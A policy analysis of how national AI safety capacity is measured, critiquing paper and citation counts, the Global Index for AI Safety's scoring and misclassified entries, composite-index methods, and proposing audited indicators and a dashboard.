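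Changing the topic can also reorder countries, even when the method stays the same. In ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, China leads the United States by 19% to 18% in research on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars. In research on AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 389 papers with American authors and 79 with British ones, which puts Britain ahead of China. A definition of safety that included more research on bias would therefore favor Britain, while including more on self-driving cars would favor China.

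A third count changed even more. Stanford HAI uses keywords to find responsible-AI papers at six leading conferences. From 2024 to 2025, the US count fell from 788 papers to 394, while China's rose from 322 to 812 and the total grew by 19%. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally.

But the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), counted only 669 American papers and 268 Chinese ones for 2024. The later edition raised both counts by about a fifth but kept the total at 1,278. The method of assigning papers to countries evidently changed between editions, which may also explain some of the reversal.

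### How much of the American decline is real

The American share of the AI safety articles counted by ETO fell from 40% to 21% over three editions. The first set of figures comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and the second from its *Still a drop in the bucket*. The approximate numbers of American articles and the total for the third edition are calculated from the totals and shares.

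| Period covered | All safety articles | American share | American articles | American share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 30% |

The number of American articles fell by more than 1,000 between the second and third editions, although the period covered had only moved forward by a year, dropping 2018 and adding 2024. With unchanged methods, the number could fall only if Americans published fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. In ETO's current data, American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the drop almost certainly comes from changes to the records.

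In *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO warned that some counts had gone down because it had rebuilt the system that links authors to organisations and countries. It also removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications as a result, though it found the loss fairly even across regions.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of the new records from the effect of the new period. If American output grew at a steady rate, the new records imply about 1,400 American articles in 2018 and 2,500 in 2024. The American total for 2018–2023 would then be

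11,829 − 2,500 + 1,400 ≈ 10,700

That is 24% of the 45,000 articles in the second edition, rather than the 30% ETO reported at the time. On this estimate, about six points of the nine-point drop between the two editions come from the new records and about three from the change of period. If the new records also reduced the total by 7%, each would account for about half of the drop.

The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, is harder to divide between causes. Replacing 2017 with 2023 added about 15,000 articles, of which only about 1,500 were American. If the change of period alone explained this, the American share of 2023's articles would have to be below 20%, after averaging 40% over the previous six years. Such a sudden drop is hard to believe. ETO warns that data for the latest two years may be incomplete, so articles that reached the database late probably contributed.

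Some of the decline is real. American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in ETO's current top ten, while China's more than quadrupled and India's grew almost 16-fold. But comparing the first edition's 40% with the third's 21% greatly overstates the change.

### Volume and influence

ETO separately counts highly cited articles, the 10% of each year's articles with the most citations. This produces a different order of countries.

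| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 230 | 19% |
| Singapore | At most 931 | 165 | At least 18% |

India publishes nearly twice as many safety articles as Australia but has fewer than half as many highly cited ones. Singapore ranks seventh for highly cited articles but is outside the top ten by volume, so it has at most 931 articles, the total for tenth-placed Japan. The United States has far more highly cited articles than China almost entirely because it publishes more, since the share of articles that are highly cited is nearly the same in both countries.

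Average citations per article can be unfair to countries whose output is growing quickly. India's articles average 13 citations, compared with 48 for American articles, but most of India's are recent and have had little time to be cited. The highly cited share largely avoids this problem because it compares articles from the same year. Only 4% of India's articles reach the most-cited tenth, so their age only partly explains the low average.

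Most countries in the table exceed 10%, even though only 10% of all articles are highly cited, partly because some articles have no recorded country. Those articles count toward the total but not toward any country, and few of them seem to be highly cited. The shares of the ten leading countries add up to 57% for all articles but 74% for highly cited ones. Whole counting also contributes, since a highly cited paper by Australian, American and Chinese authors adds one to each country's count. Some of Australia's and Singapore's success may therefore reflect good choices of foreign partners, which is useful but not the same as leading the research.

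Citations have other weaknesses as a measure of influence. Researchers can cite themselves and their colleagues, so a large national community that mostly cites its own members will look more influential than it is. ETO does not mention correcting for this in its description of its method. Its figures also omit papers published only in Chinese, and its database misses many citations in Chinese journals.

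Citation delay is a more serious problem for safety research, because a technique for catching deception in a model released last month will have few citations when evaluators most need it. Citation counts also partly reflect convenience. A survey article can collect hundreds of citations from people looking for a quick reference, while a careful replication may get almost none.

### Alignment as a narrower field

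Most of the papers in these counts have little to do with whether a frontier model would deceive its testers or help someone build a weapon. The best available narrow count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which covers every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences. An AI model used the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers to sort them into four groups, including one for fairness and ethics and one for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The group for safety in the narrower sense contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2%.

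Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Alignment training methods account for 457. Only 55 papers deal with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and 34 with scheming and deception. For 2019 to 2024, the narrow count contains 585 papers, about one for every hundred in ETO's broad count. Part of this gap exists because ETO covers far more than the narrow count's three conferences, but the two counts also define "AI safety articles" very differently.

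The definition also changes the apparent growth of the field. Between 2023 and 2025 the narrow count rose from 101 papers a year to 744, more than sevenfold. Stanford HAI's count of security and safety papers, which covers the same three conferences and three more, rose from 276 to 641. By 2025 the narrow count was larger, even though it covered fewer conferences. Either Stanford's keywords miss much of the newer work or the AI model applies the label too broadly.

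The narrow count has no breakdown by country. Its data and code are public, so someone could add one using authors' listed affiliations. Until then, comparisons of countries' alignment research have to rely on scattered evidence.

*The State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the six months before its publication in May 2024, a rate of about 180 a year. If Chinese output grew steadily, ETO's broader count implies roughly 1,600 safety articles in 2023 and 2,100 in 2024, about ten times as many. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of the frontier safety papers, so the departure of a few professors could noticeably reduce China's capacity while barely changing the broader count.

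### Research that never reaches a database

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data. Bosch, a German maker of car parts and household appliances, is eighth with 93. OpenAI and Anthropic appear much more prominent in the narrow count, with staff on 74 and 51 papers respectively, although that count also includes papers from 2025 and 2026.

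ETO covers only public research and warns that companies and armed forces may never write up some of their work. Safety researchers also often publish in blog posts and reports on their own websites, which conference counts leave out. The narrow count contains nine papers on control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, but only five on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. The AuditBench experiment relied on such models, so the count understates the subject's importance to evaluators.

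Only three papers cover biological risk. Researchers may keep some of this work private to prevent misuse, and no publication count would include the work of a country's classified biology team, even an excellent one.

These gaps probably lower the United States' count the most, since it has most of the frontier developers. Listing the organisations known to do safety research in each country and checking their websites every year would catch many of the missing reports, but whoever made the list would probably know the English-speaking groups best.

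### Relabelling, bonuses and AI-written papers

The easiest way to raise a national count is to change a few words in an abstract. ETO trained its classifier using 83 rules, 69 of them based on keywords, other text patterns or dates. Adding "safe and trustworthy" to an abstract about predicting traffic may make the paper more likely to be counted as safety research. If a ministry sets aside money for AI safety, many researchers will relabel their existing work to qualify.

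The narrow count may already include some relabelled work. In 2019, five of its nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. An influx of new people would produce this pattern, but so would old kinds of work under a more fashionable name. Somebody would have to read the papers to tell which.

Cash bonuses for publishing can inflate paper counts further by encouraging researchers to split one study into three papers. Many Chinese universities paid such bonuses for years for papers in international journals, until the central government told them to stop in 2020. Universities that base promotions on the number of papers published create much the same incentive.

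AI has made it much easier to pad a country's publication count, and a cap on submissions would do little to prevent this. Suppose a website where researchers post papers before peer review accepted only two papers a month from each submitter. The cap might stop one person from flooding the site, but ten people taking turns as submitters could still post 240 papers a year. A thousand researchers could post 24,000, about twice the number of safety articles that ETO credits to the United States over six years.

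Papers written with AI can still report real discoveries, so excluding all of them would be a mistake. But a paper is no longer evidence of at least a few weeks of somebody's work. If researchers in one country adopt AI writing tools a year before those in another, the first country's count could jump even if its researchers are discovering no more than before.

### Measures that require someone to check the work

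Experts could read a random sample of each country's papers without knowing who wrote them. They would judge whether each paper contains a correct and new result that would help someone find or fix a dangerous property of an AI system. The estimated number of useful papers is then

useful papers = all papers × useful share of the sample

Suppose experts read 100 papers from each of two invented countries.

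| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Useful papers in the sample | 8 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Estimated useful papers | 400 | 300 |
| Range, allowing for chance in the sample | About 200 to 750 | About 220 to 400 |

The sample is too small to show which country produces more useful research, but it shows that any advantage Country A has is much smaller than its five-to-one lead in papers. If Country A published another 5,000 worthless papers, its paper count would double, but the useful share of its sample would fall by about half, so the estimate of its useful papers would barely change.

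Experts will disagree about how useful a paper is. ETO's annotators disagreed on a quarter of the papers when they only had to decide whether each one was about safety, and usefulness is harder to judge. Each paper therefore needs several readers from different countries. If three readers each spent two hours on a paper, reviewing 100 papers from each of ten countries would take 6,000 hours, or a little over three years of one specialist's working time. A foundation or a group of governments could afford this.

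Replication is a stricter check, in which another team repeats the experiment, ideally on a newer model as well, to see whether it gets the same result. AI systems that write code and run experiments should make this much easier. However, replication works best for papers with public code and models. A finding about a closed model may be impossible to repeat once the developer withdraws the model. Trivial results may also be the easiest to reproduce.

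Adoption by developers comes closest to showing that research made AI safer. The record would list each case in which a developer states in its documents that it uses another organization's method to train, test or monitor its models. It should exclude companies' use of their own researchers' methods, which would favor countries with frontier developers. However, developers keep many of their methods secret, and they may adopt a method because it is cheap or convenient. Credit is also hard to divide when a team in one country improves an idea from another.

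### Which publication measures to use

Expert-rated samples track research capacity best, because they depend on what a country's researchers found. Adoption is stronger evidence for an individual finding, but the cases are too few and too uneven to compare many countries. The highly cited share is a reasonable substitute where nobody has rated a sample. Total papers are a poor guide to capacity, especially when safety is defined broadly. They also measure only the capacity located in a country, and a government can't assume that the professors who wrote the papers will help it test a model.

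Paper counts are also the easiest of these measures to inflate, and AI is making this easier. Citations take more effort to fake, though groups of researchers can agree to cite one another. When experts rate a sample of a country's papers, publishing more weak papers does little to raise its score, as long as the organisers choose the sample at random and the experts don't know where the papers come from. A government could try to influence the experts, so the organisers should publish the individual ratings without the experts' names.

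The main strength of paper counts is that they can be compared across countries, since one database can cover almost every country for the same years. Counts from different editions or databases lose this advantage, so each edition should recalculate earlier years with its current method. A sensible approach would be to count papers under a narrow definition, divide credit for joint papers by author, publish the list of papers, and then have experts rate samples from the countries with the most papers. Countries with only 30 or 40 such papers a year wouldn't need a sample, because the experts could read them all.

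## Combining the indicators without hiding weaknesses

A country can publish thousands of safety papers even if nobody there has access to new models before release. Anyone who gives that country a single safety score has to decide how far the papers make up for the missing access. The *Global Index for AI Safety*, from February 2025, seems to be the only published ranking of countries specifically on AI safety, and its results depend heavily on such choices.

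### How the safety ranking works

The index gives each of 40 countries a score out of 100, which combines 12 dimensions in six pillars. The United States leads with 76.0, just ahead of Britain (74.6) and China (72.7), and Peru comes last with 15.8.

| Pillar | What earns points | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Good cybersecurity and few recorded AI incidents | A UN agency's cybersecurity index; the OECD's incident monitor |
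| National institutions | A safety institute, network or similar body | Public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws, and technical or policy frameworks | Public information |
| Research | Safety papers and patents | A computer science bibliography; UN patent data |
| International participation | Taking part in up to ten declarations, meetings and commitments | Lists of participants |
| Existential safety | Plans for AI that could threaten humanity's survival | Grades for AI companies; no government earned points |

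The safety index turns counts of incidents and declarations into scores with a method from AGILE, the same researchers' broader index of AI governance. Zeng and colleagues give a country at the average 50 points and add or subtract 25 for each standard deviation above or below it, within limits of 0 and 100. They repeat the calculation without the most extreme values, because a few huge totals would otherwise push the other countries' scores close together. AGILE weights its pillars equally, but the safety index doesn't state how it weights or combines its six pillars, so outsiders can't recalculate a country's total.

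### What earns a country its points

Nine of the 40 countries have a national safety institution on the index's list, and eight of those nine hold the top eight places. The list gives each body's name and founding date but not its staff numbers, budget or access to models, so an institute with 100 evaluators looks the same as an office with two. France's entry is an evaluation centre that two existing organisations had agreed to set up.

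The ninth institution, which the index calls the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, is an Argentine unit that uses AI for policing, not a safety institute. Its Spanish name means a unit for AI *applied to* security, and the government notice that the index cites is about new tools for fighting cybercrime. When the security ministry created the unit in July 2024, it listed tasks such as predicting crimes from past data, monitoring social media and recognising faces in camera footage, none of which involves testing whether an AI model is dangerous.

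Argentina ranks 13th on the index with 27.9 points, although it took part in none of the ten international initiatives and has no laws or frameworks on the index's lists. It ranks ahead of Switzerland, which took part in five of the initiatives and has 402 safety papers in the index's data. If the six pillars count equally and Argentina's police unit earned full marks for institutions, that unit accounts for 16.7 of the country's points, and without them Argentina would score 11.2 and rank last.

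Many of the laws that earn points also have little to do with AI, as the researchers acknowledge. The American entry is a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Canada's is a cybersecurity bill that Parliament had not passed. France and the Netherlands have no law on the list, although the EU's AI Act had been in force in both since August 2024. The index's text lists New Zealand as having both a law and a framework, but its appendix lists Singapore instead.

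Signing a declaration takes a government very little effort, and some of the credit doesn't depend on governments at all. One of the ten initiatives is a 2023 statement on AI risk that individual scientists and executives signed. Ten of the countries, including Russia, Poland and Sweden, get credit for this statement and none of the other initiatives.

In the existential safety pillar, government strategy counts for 60% and company grades for 40%. No government earned points for strategy, so only the United States, Britain and China, the three countries with graded companies, could score above zero. Britain gets credit for Google DeepMind's grade but not for the safety commitments that Google signed in 2024. The grades come from the Future of Life Institute, which published a newer edition in July 2026.

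Small scoring decisions matter a lot in the middle of the table, where only 2.9 points separate the 11 countries from Argentina (13th) to Israel (23rd). Ranks still make good headlines, such as Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally*. Saudi Arabia's entries for laws and frameworks are an anti-cybercrime law and a company's tool for checking AI models.

### Merits, makers and a successor

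The index covers institutions, research and legal instruments for safety, which the general rankings barely cover. Its appendix links to the evidence for each institution and law, so an outsider can find the problem with Argentina's entry in a few minutes. The researchers also left the government half of the existential safety pillar empty rather than fill it with something easier to count.

Yi Zeng led the work with colleagues at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, using Chinese state funding. Zeng writes that the index does not aim to sort countries into paragons and laggards, but a chart that ranks them to one decimal place encourages readers to do so. According to the Future of Life Institute, Zeng also sits on the review panel for its 2026 company grades. A new country ranking that used those grades would therefore include some of his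 judgements.

No second edition seems to have appeared. The closest thing to a successor is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Zeng led with researchers at Renmin University and Cambridge. It grades 24 countries on 22 indicators, from S (best) to D, and deliberately gives no country an overall score or rank. The researchers no longer count general cybersecurity laws, and they treat a rule as implemented only if there are records of action, such as an enforcement decision or an emergency exercise. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting AI standards, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and a fifth for controlling how AI systems are put to use.

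This is a clear improvement, but the grade still doesn't account for size. To get the top grade for safety research, a country needs a national institution or programme, dedicated funding, an official risk framework and a public report since 2024, and it could meet all four requirements with an office of five people.

### Rescaling, gaps and weights

The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote the standard guide to building such indexes, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). Its ten steps start with defining what the index should measure. That choice can greatly change a country's rank. Norway and Ireland rank first and third of 135 countries in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which includes labour, inclusion and public services, but 28th and 29th of 40 in the safety ranking.

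Once the indicators are chosen, they need a common scale, since nobody can add a number of evaluators to a level of access. A common method sets the worst country at 0 and the best at 1:

rescaled score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose five countries have 5, 20, 40, 60 and 400 evaluators. If the smallest team scores 0 and the largest scores 1, the five scores are 0, 0.04, 0.09, 0.14 and 1. On this scale, a team of 60 looks hardly better than a team of five because the largest team is so big, although 60 people could test several models at once and five would struggle with one. Taking logarithms first, so that every doubling counts equally, gives 0, 0.32, 0.47, 0.57 and 1, which is closer to the real differences.

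On either scale, a country can lose points just because another country hired more people. A fixed target, such as full marks for 100 evaluators, avoids this, but whoever builds the index has to justify the target.

Missing data are harder to handle. The handbook distinguishes gaps that arise by chance from gaps that depend on the missing value itself. Safety data probably have many gaps of the second kind, because a government with poor access to models has a reason not to publish the figures. When there is no earlier figure, AGILE fills a gap using the country's other scores. If a country scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 on three parts of safety capacity and does not publish its access to models, this method would give it about 0.87 for access, even if the true figure were 0.1.

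Counting every missing value as zero would encourage governments to report, but it would also penalize countries that merely keep poor records. A more honest method is to calculate the total twice, once with the lowest possible value in place of the missing one and once with the highest. In this example, the simple average would be between 0.65 and 0.90, which would show readers how uncertain the result is.

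Weights, including equal weights, are "essentially value judgements", in the handbook's words. If three of five indicators measure staff and the other two measure access and freedom to report, equal weights give staff 60% of the total. The OECD and its partners tried five ways of weighting a UN index of technological achievement for 23 countries. Finland came first every time, but South Korea ranged from 2nd to 6th and Norway from 5th to 16th.

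That exercise is a simple sensitivity test. A fuller test repeats the calculation thousands of times with different weights, scales and methods for filling in missing data, then reports each country's range of ranks. The safety ranking has no such test. Readers who see Norway ranked "5th to 16th" will draw more cautious conclusions than those who see "12th".

### Whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another

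Suppose two countries have the following scores between 0 and 1. Country A has excellent people but hardly any access to models.

| | People | Access | Research | Freedom to report | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.50 |
| Country B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

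arithmetic mean of A = (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.675

geometric mean of A = ⁴√(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.50

Country A leads when the indicator scores are averaged, but Country B leads when they are multiplied. In the arithmetic mean, a point gained on any other indicator makes up for a point lost on access. Multiplication makes a very low score much harder to offset.

Multiplying the scores suits safety capacity better, because strength in one part does little to make up for weakness in another. If each score were the chance that one part works, the parts would all work 6.5% of the time in Country A and 13% in Country B. The scores are not probabilities, but the same reasoning applies.

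The choice of mean also changes how much a country's overall score rises when its government improves one indicator. If Country A raised its score for access from 0.1 to 0.2, its arithmetic mean would rise by 0.025, the same as if it raised its score for people from 0.9 to 1. Its geometric mean would rise by about 0.095 for the improvement in access and only 0.013 for the improvement in people. Under the geometric mean, a minister who wanted a higher score would therefore have a good reason to work on access, the country's actual problem.

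Weights can matter as much as the kind of mean. If the other three parts share the remaining weight equally, Country A scores higher on the arithmetic mean when access has a weight below about 35%, and Country B scores higher on the geometric mean when access has a weight above about 17%. Equal weights give access 25%, so the two means rank the countries differently. Publishing only one of the results would hide this disagreement from readers.

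The geometric mean has its own problems. With access at 0.2, Country A would tie with Country B, which some people will find too generous to a country that still has so little access. A single zero also reduces the whole score to zero. That is reasonable if a country has no evaluators, but some scales give the worst country a 0 even if all the countries are quite good. The geometric mean therefore needs a scale on which zero means that a country has none of what is being measured.

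A stricter alternative is to set minimum conditions. The World Internet Conference gives its top grades only to countries that meet every condition for them, or at least one from each of several groups, so strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. An index could also print each country's lowest score beside its total. Country A would then appear as "0.50, lowest 0.1 (access)".

A sensible index would add indicators that can substitute for each other and multiply the rest. Arithmetic means are therefore still suitable within each part. For example, computing hours on a university machine and on a national one can largely replace each other, so they can be added.

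### Rankings, dashboards and visits

A dashboard shows the indicators side by side without a total, so there is no need to choose a mean, and Country A's problem with access would be obvious. The handbook describes a long dispute over whether to calculate a total. Some people want one because it attracts attention from the press and politicians, while others would stop at the separate indicators because they consider any weights arbitrary. The OECD publishes composite indexes itself but warns that users often misinterpret them because they can't see how the makers arrived at the numbers.

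Dashboards can also mislead, since a government can quote its best score and ignore the others. Stanford's tool, which Fattorini and colleagues describe as interactive and customisable, is a compromise that offers a ranking but lets users adapt the comparison. This flexibility is good for researchers, but a press office can also use it to choose a comparison that favours its own country.

A ranking or dashboard is no more reliable than its data, most of which comes from governments. The main alternative is to send experts to assess a country in person, as other fields have done for years.

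The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced Joint External Evaluations in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A committee reviewing the WHO's health rules had recommended in 2014 that countries stop relying only on self-assessment. Evaluation is voluntary, and a country starts by grading itself from 1 to 5 on about 50 indicators. Outside experts then visit for about a week, question officials and agree on final grades with them.

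Visiting evaluators can ask follow-up questions, which a database does not allow. But the host country decides when to invite them and has a say in its own grades, so the grades may be generous. China and India had not been evaluated when COVID-19 arrived. In the early comparison with COVID-19 deaths, these grades did no better than the Global Health Security Index.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has more power over the countries it examines. Its teams spend two weeks or more in a country, and other members debate their report before adopting it. The country receives one set of grades for its laws, measured against 40 recommendations, and another for 11 practical outcomes.

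Those separate grades would be worth copying for AI. According to the task force's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), the share of countries with satisfactory laws and rules rose from 36% in 2012 to 76%, but results in practice lagged far behind. A single grade could have hidden that gap, since governments find it easier to pass a law than to make it work.

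A bad evaluation can put a country on the task force's public "grey list". *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The prospect of such a large loss can persuade a reluctant parliament to pass reforms, but it also gives the government a strong reason to coach witnesses before the evaluators visit and lobby the other members afterwards.

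The accuracy of these grades is also in doubt. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?*, argue that there has been very little real evaluation of whether the controls achieve their goals. In 2018 Britain received one of the top two grades for eight of the 11 outcomes, the best result of any country so far in that round. Yet its National Crime Agency has estimated that laundering through Britain and British companies could exceed £100 billion a year. A huge financial centre can have good controls and still have that much laundering, but the grades don't measure how much takes place.

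A visit to an AI safety institute could reveal more than either of these, because the visitors could watch people work. They could give the institute's evaluators an unfamiliar open-weight model and see what the evaluators try, interview staff without their managers, and read unpublished reports in a secure room. Six experts who each spent three weeks on a country, including preparation and writing, would cost about $121,000 at the American rate used earlier, plus travel, so visiting ten countries a year would cost somewhat more than $1.2 million.

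Secrecy would be the main obstacle. Few governments would let experts from a rival country read their tests for biological weapons, but a team of allies only might be too lenient. Visitors could leave out the most sensitive tests and say so in their report.

### Audits, random checks and changing indicators

Most countries won't have a visit every year, but their national auditors can check the figures between visits. These auditors already see payrolls and contracts, and many have staff who can handle secrets. They can check a sample rather than everything. Suppose an institute lists 50 evaluators, five of whom never test anything. An auditor who interviews ten of the 50 at random has a 69% chance of reaching at least one of the five, and 20 interviews raise the chance to 93%.

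To check access, auditors can compare the institute's records with the developer's. The compilers need checking too, as the World Bank's Doing Business ranking showed. They could publish the raw data and a fixed closing date before calculating any scores, so that anyone could see late changes.

Goodhart's law also applies to details of a measure that people know in advance. If governments know which five models will count as major releases, they will concentrate on getting access to those five. An independent panel could make the list after the year ends, using criteria it published at the start. It could also vary the questions visitors ask.

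Changing the indicators themselves is more disruptive because it breaks the comparison with earlier years. Publishers could limit this by keeping a core set of indicators fixed, replacing one or two others at a time, and publishing both the old and new versions for a year. Readers could then tell real improvement from a change in method.

### All the indicators against the three tests

The table below applies the three tests to the main indicators of safety capacity. The last column describes the data that exist now.

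| Indicator | Tracks capacity? | Hard to inflate? | Comparable across countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a safety institute | Poorly | No | Yes |
| Declarations signed | Poorly | No | Yes |
| Filled evaluator posts | Fairly well | Partly, with published pay bands | Poorly |
| Announced funding | Poorly | No | Poorly |
| Audited spending | Partly | Yes | Poorly |
| Computing used for safety research | Partly | Partly | Almost no data |
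| Access agreements | Poorly | No | Partly |
| Level and days of access before release | Fairly well | Yes | Poorly |
| Models tested, reports published | Poorly | No | Poorly |
| Flaws confirmed by developers | Fairly well | Mostly | Poorly |
| Blind test with planted flaws | Well, for the flaws it includes | Yes, if the flaws stay secret | No data yet |
| Findings that embarrass the government | Freedom to report, not skill | Yes | Poorly |
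| Recorded AI incidents | Poorly | No | Only as news coverage |
| Legal duty to report incidents | Poorly | No | Partly |
| Share of incidents investigated | Fairly well | Partly | Almost no data |
| Audited incident-reporting rate | Well | Yes | No data yet |
| Total safety papers | Poorly | No | Yes, within one edition |
| Highly cited share of papers | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Papers that experts rate as useful | Well, for research | Yes | No data yet |
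| Methods adopted by developers | Well, for single findings | Partly | Poorly |

The highly cited share of papers is the only indicator in the table that is comparable today and does at least moderately well on the other two tests. This largely explains the choice of indicators in the safety ranking, which was limited to data available for all 40 countries it covered. So better formulas won't help much until governments publish better data.

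### A small set that most countries could report now

Most of the missing figures already exist in somebody's files. Five of them would cover much of safety capacity at little cost.

| What to report each year | Who has the figures | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Filled evaluator posts in full-time equivalents on a fixed date, with borrowed staff listed separately | The institute or its ministry | National auditors |
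| Money spent on evaluations and safety research, with company credits listed separately | The ministry's accounts | National auditors |
| Level of access and working days before release, for each major model | The institute and the developers | Each against the other |
| Evaluations completed, how many the institute published, and who withheld the rest | The institute | A parliamentary committee |
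| Incident reports received, and how many led to a published cause | Regulators and computer emergency teams | Auditors, using a random sample |

Many countries would report mostly zeros, which would be useful because a parliament learns more from a zero for evaluators than from 13th place in a ranking. Outside researchers could add a sixth figure, the number of safety papers that experts rate as useful, without asking any government.

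These figures are best published as a dashboard, with a date and a quality note for each entry. If a newspaper or funder insists on a total, the compilers could use a geometric mean, show the range of ranks and group countries into broad bands. They should leave incident counts out of the total.

It is less clear who should compile the figures. The international network of safety institutes has the expertise, but its members would be assessing themselves. The OECD has long experience with statistics and already runs the incident monitor, but China isn't a member. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would have the opposite problem if the US government saw it as Chinese. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that such mistrust is growing. The UN's scientific panel on AI may be the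 most acceptable host, with a group of universities doing the calculations.

The countries with the most capacity may be the most likely to refuse to disclose it. The United States has restricted what its centre publishes, and China may not want to reveal how much testing its security agencies do. Developers could object to publishing when governments got access to their models, since this would show which governments they trusted and how little time they allowed. Countries with very small teams may be too embarrassed to report their size.

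If a body refuses to provide data, the dashboard should show the refusal and name the body, rather than show a zero or an estimate. The compilers could still fill some of the gaps from other sources. If the US centre won't report how many working days it had with a model, the developer may do so. If neither does, the developer's safety report sometimes names the outside testers and describes what they found.
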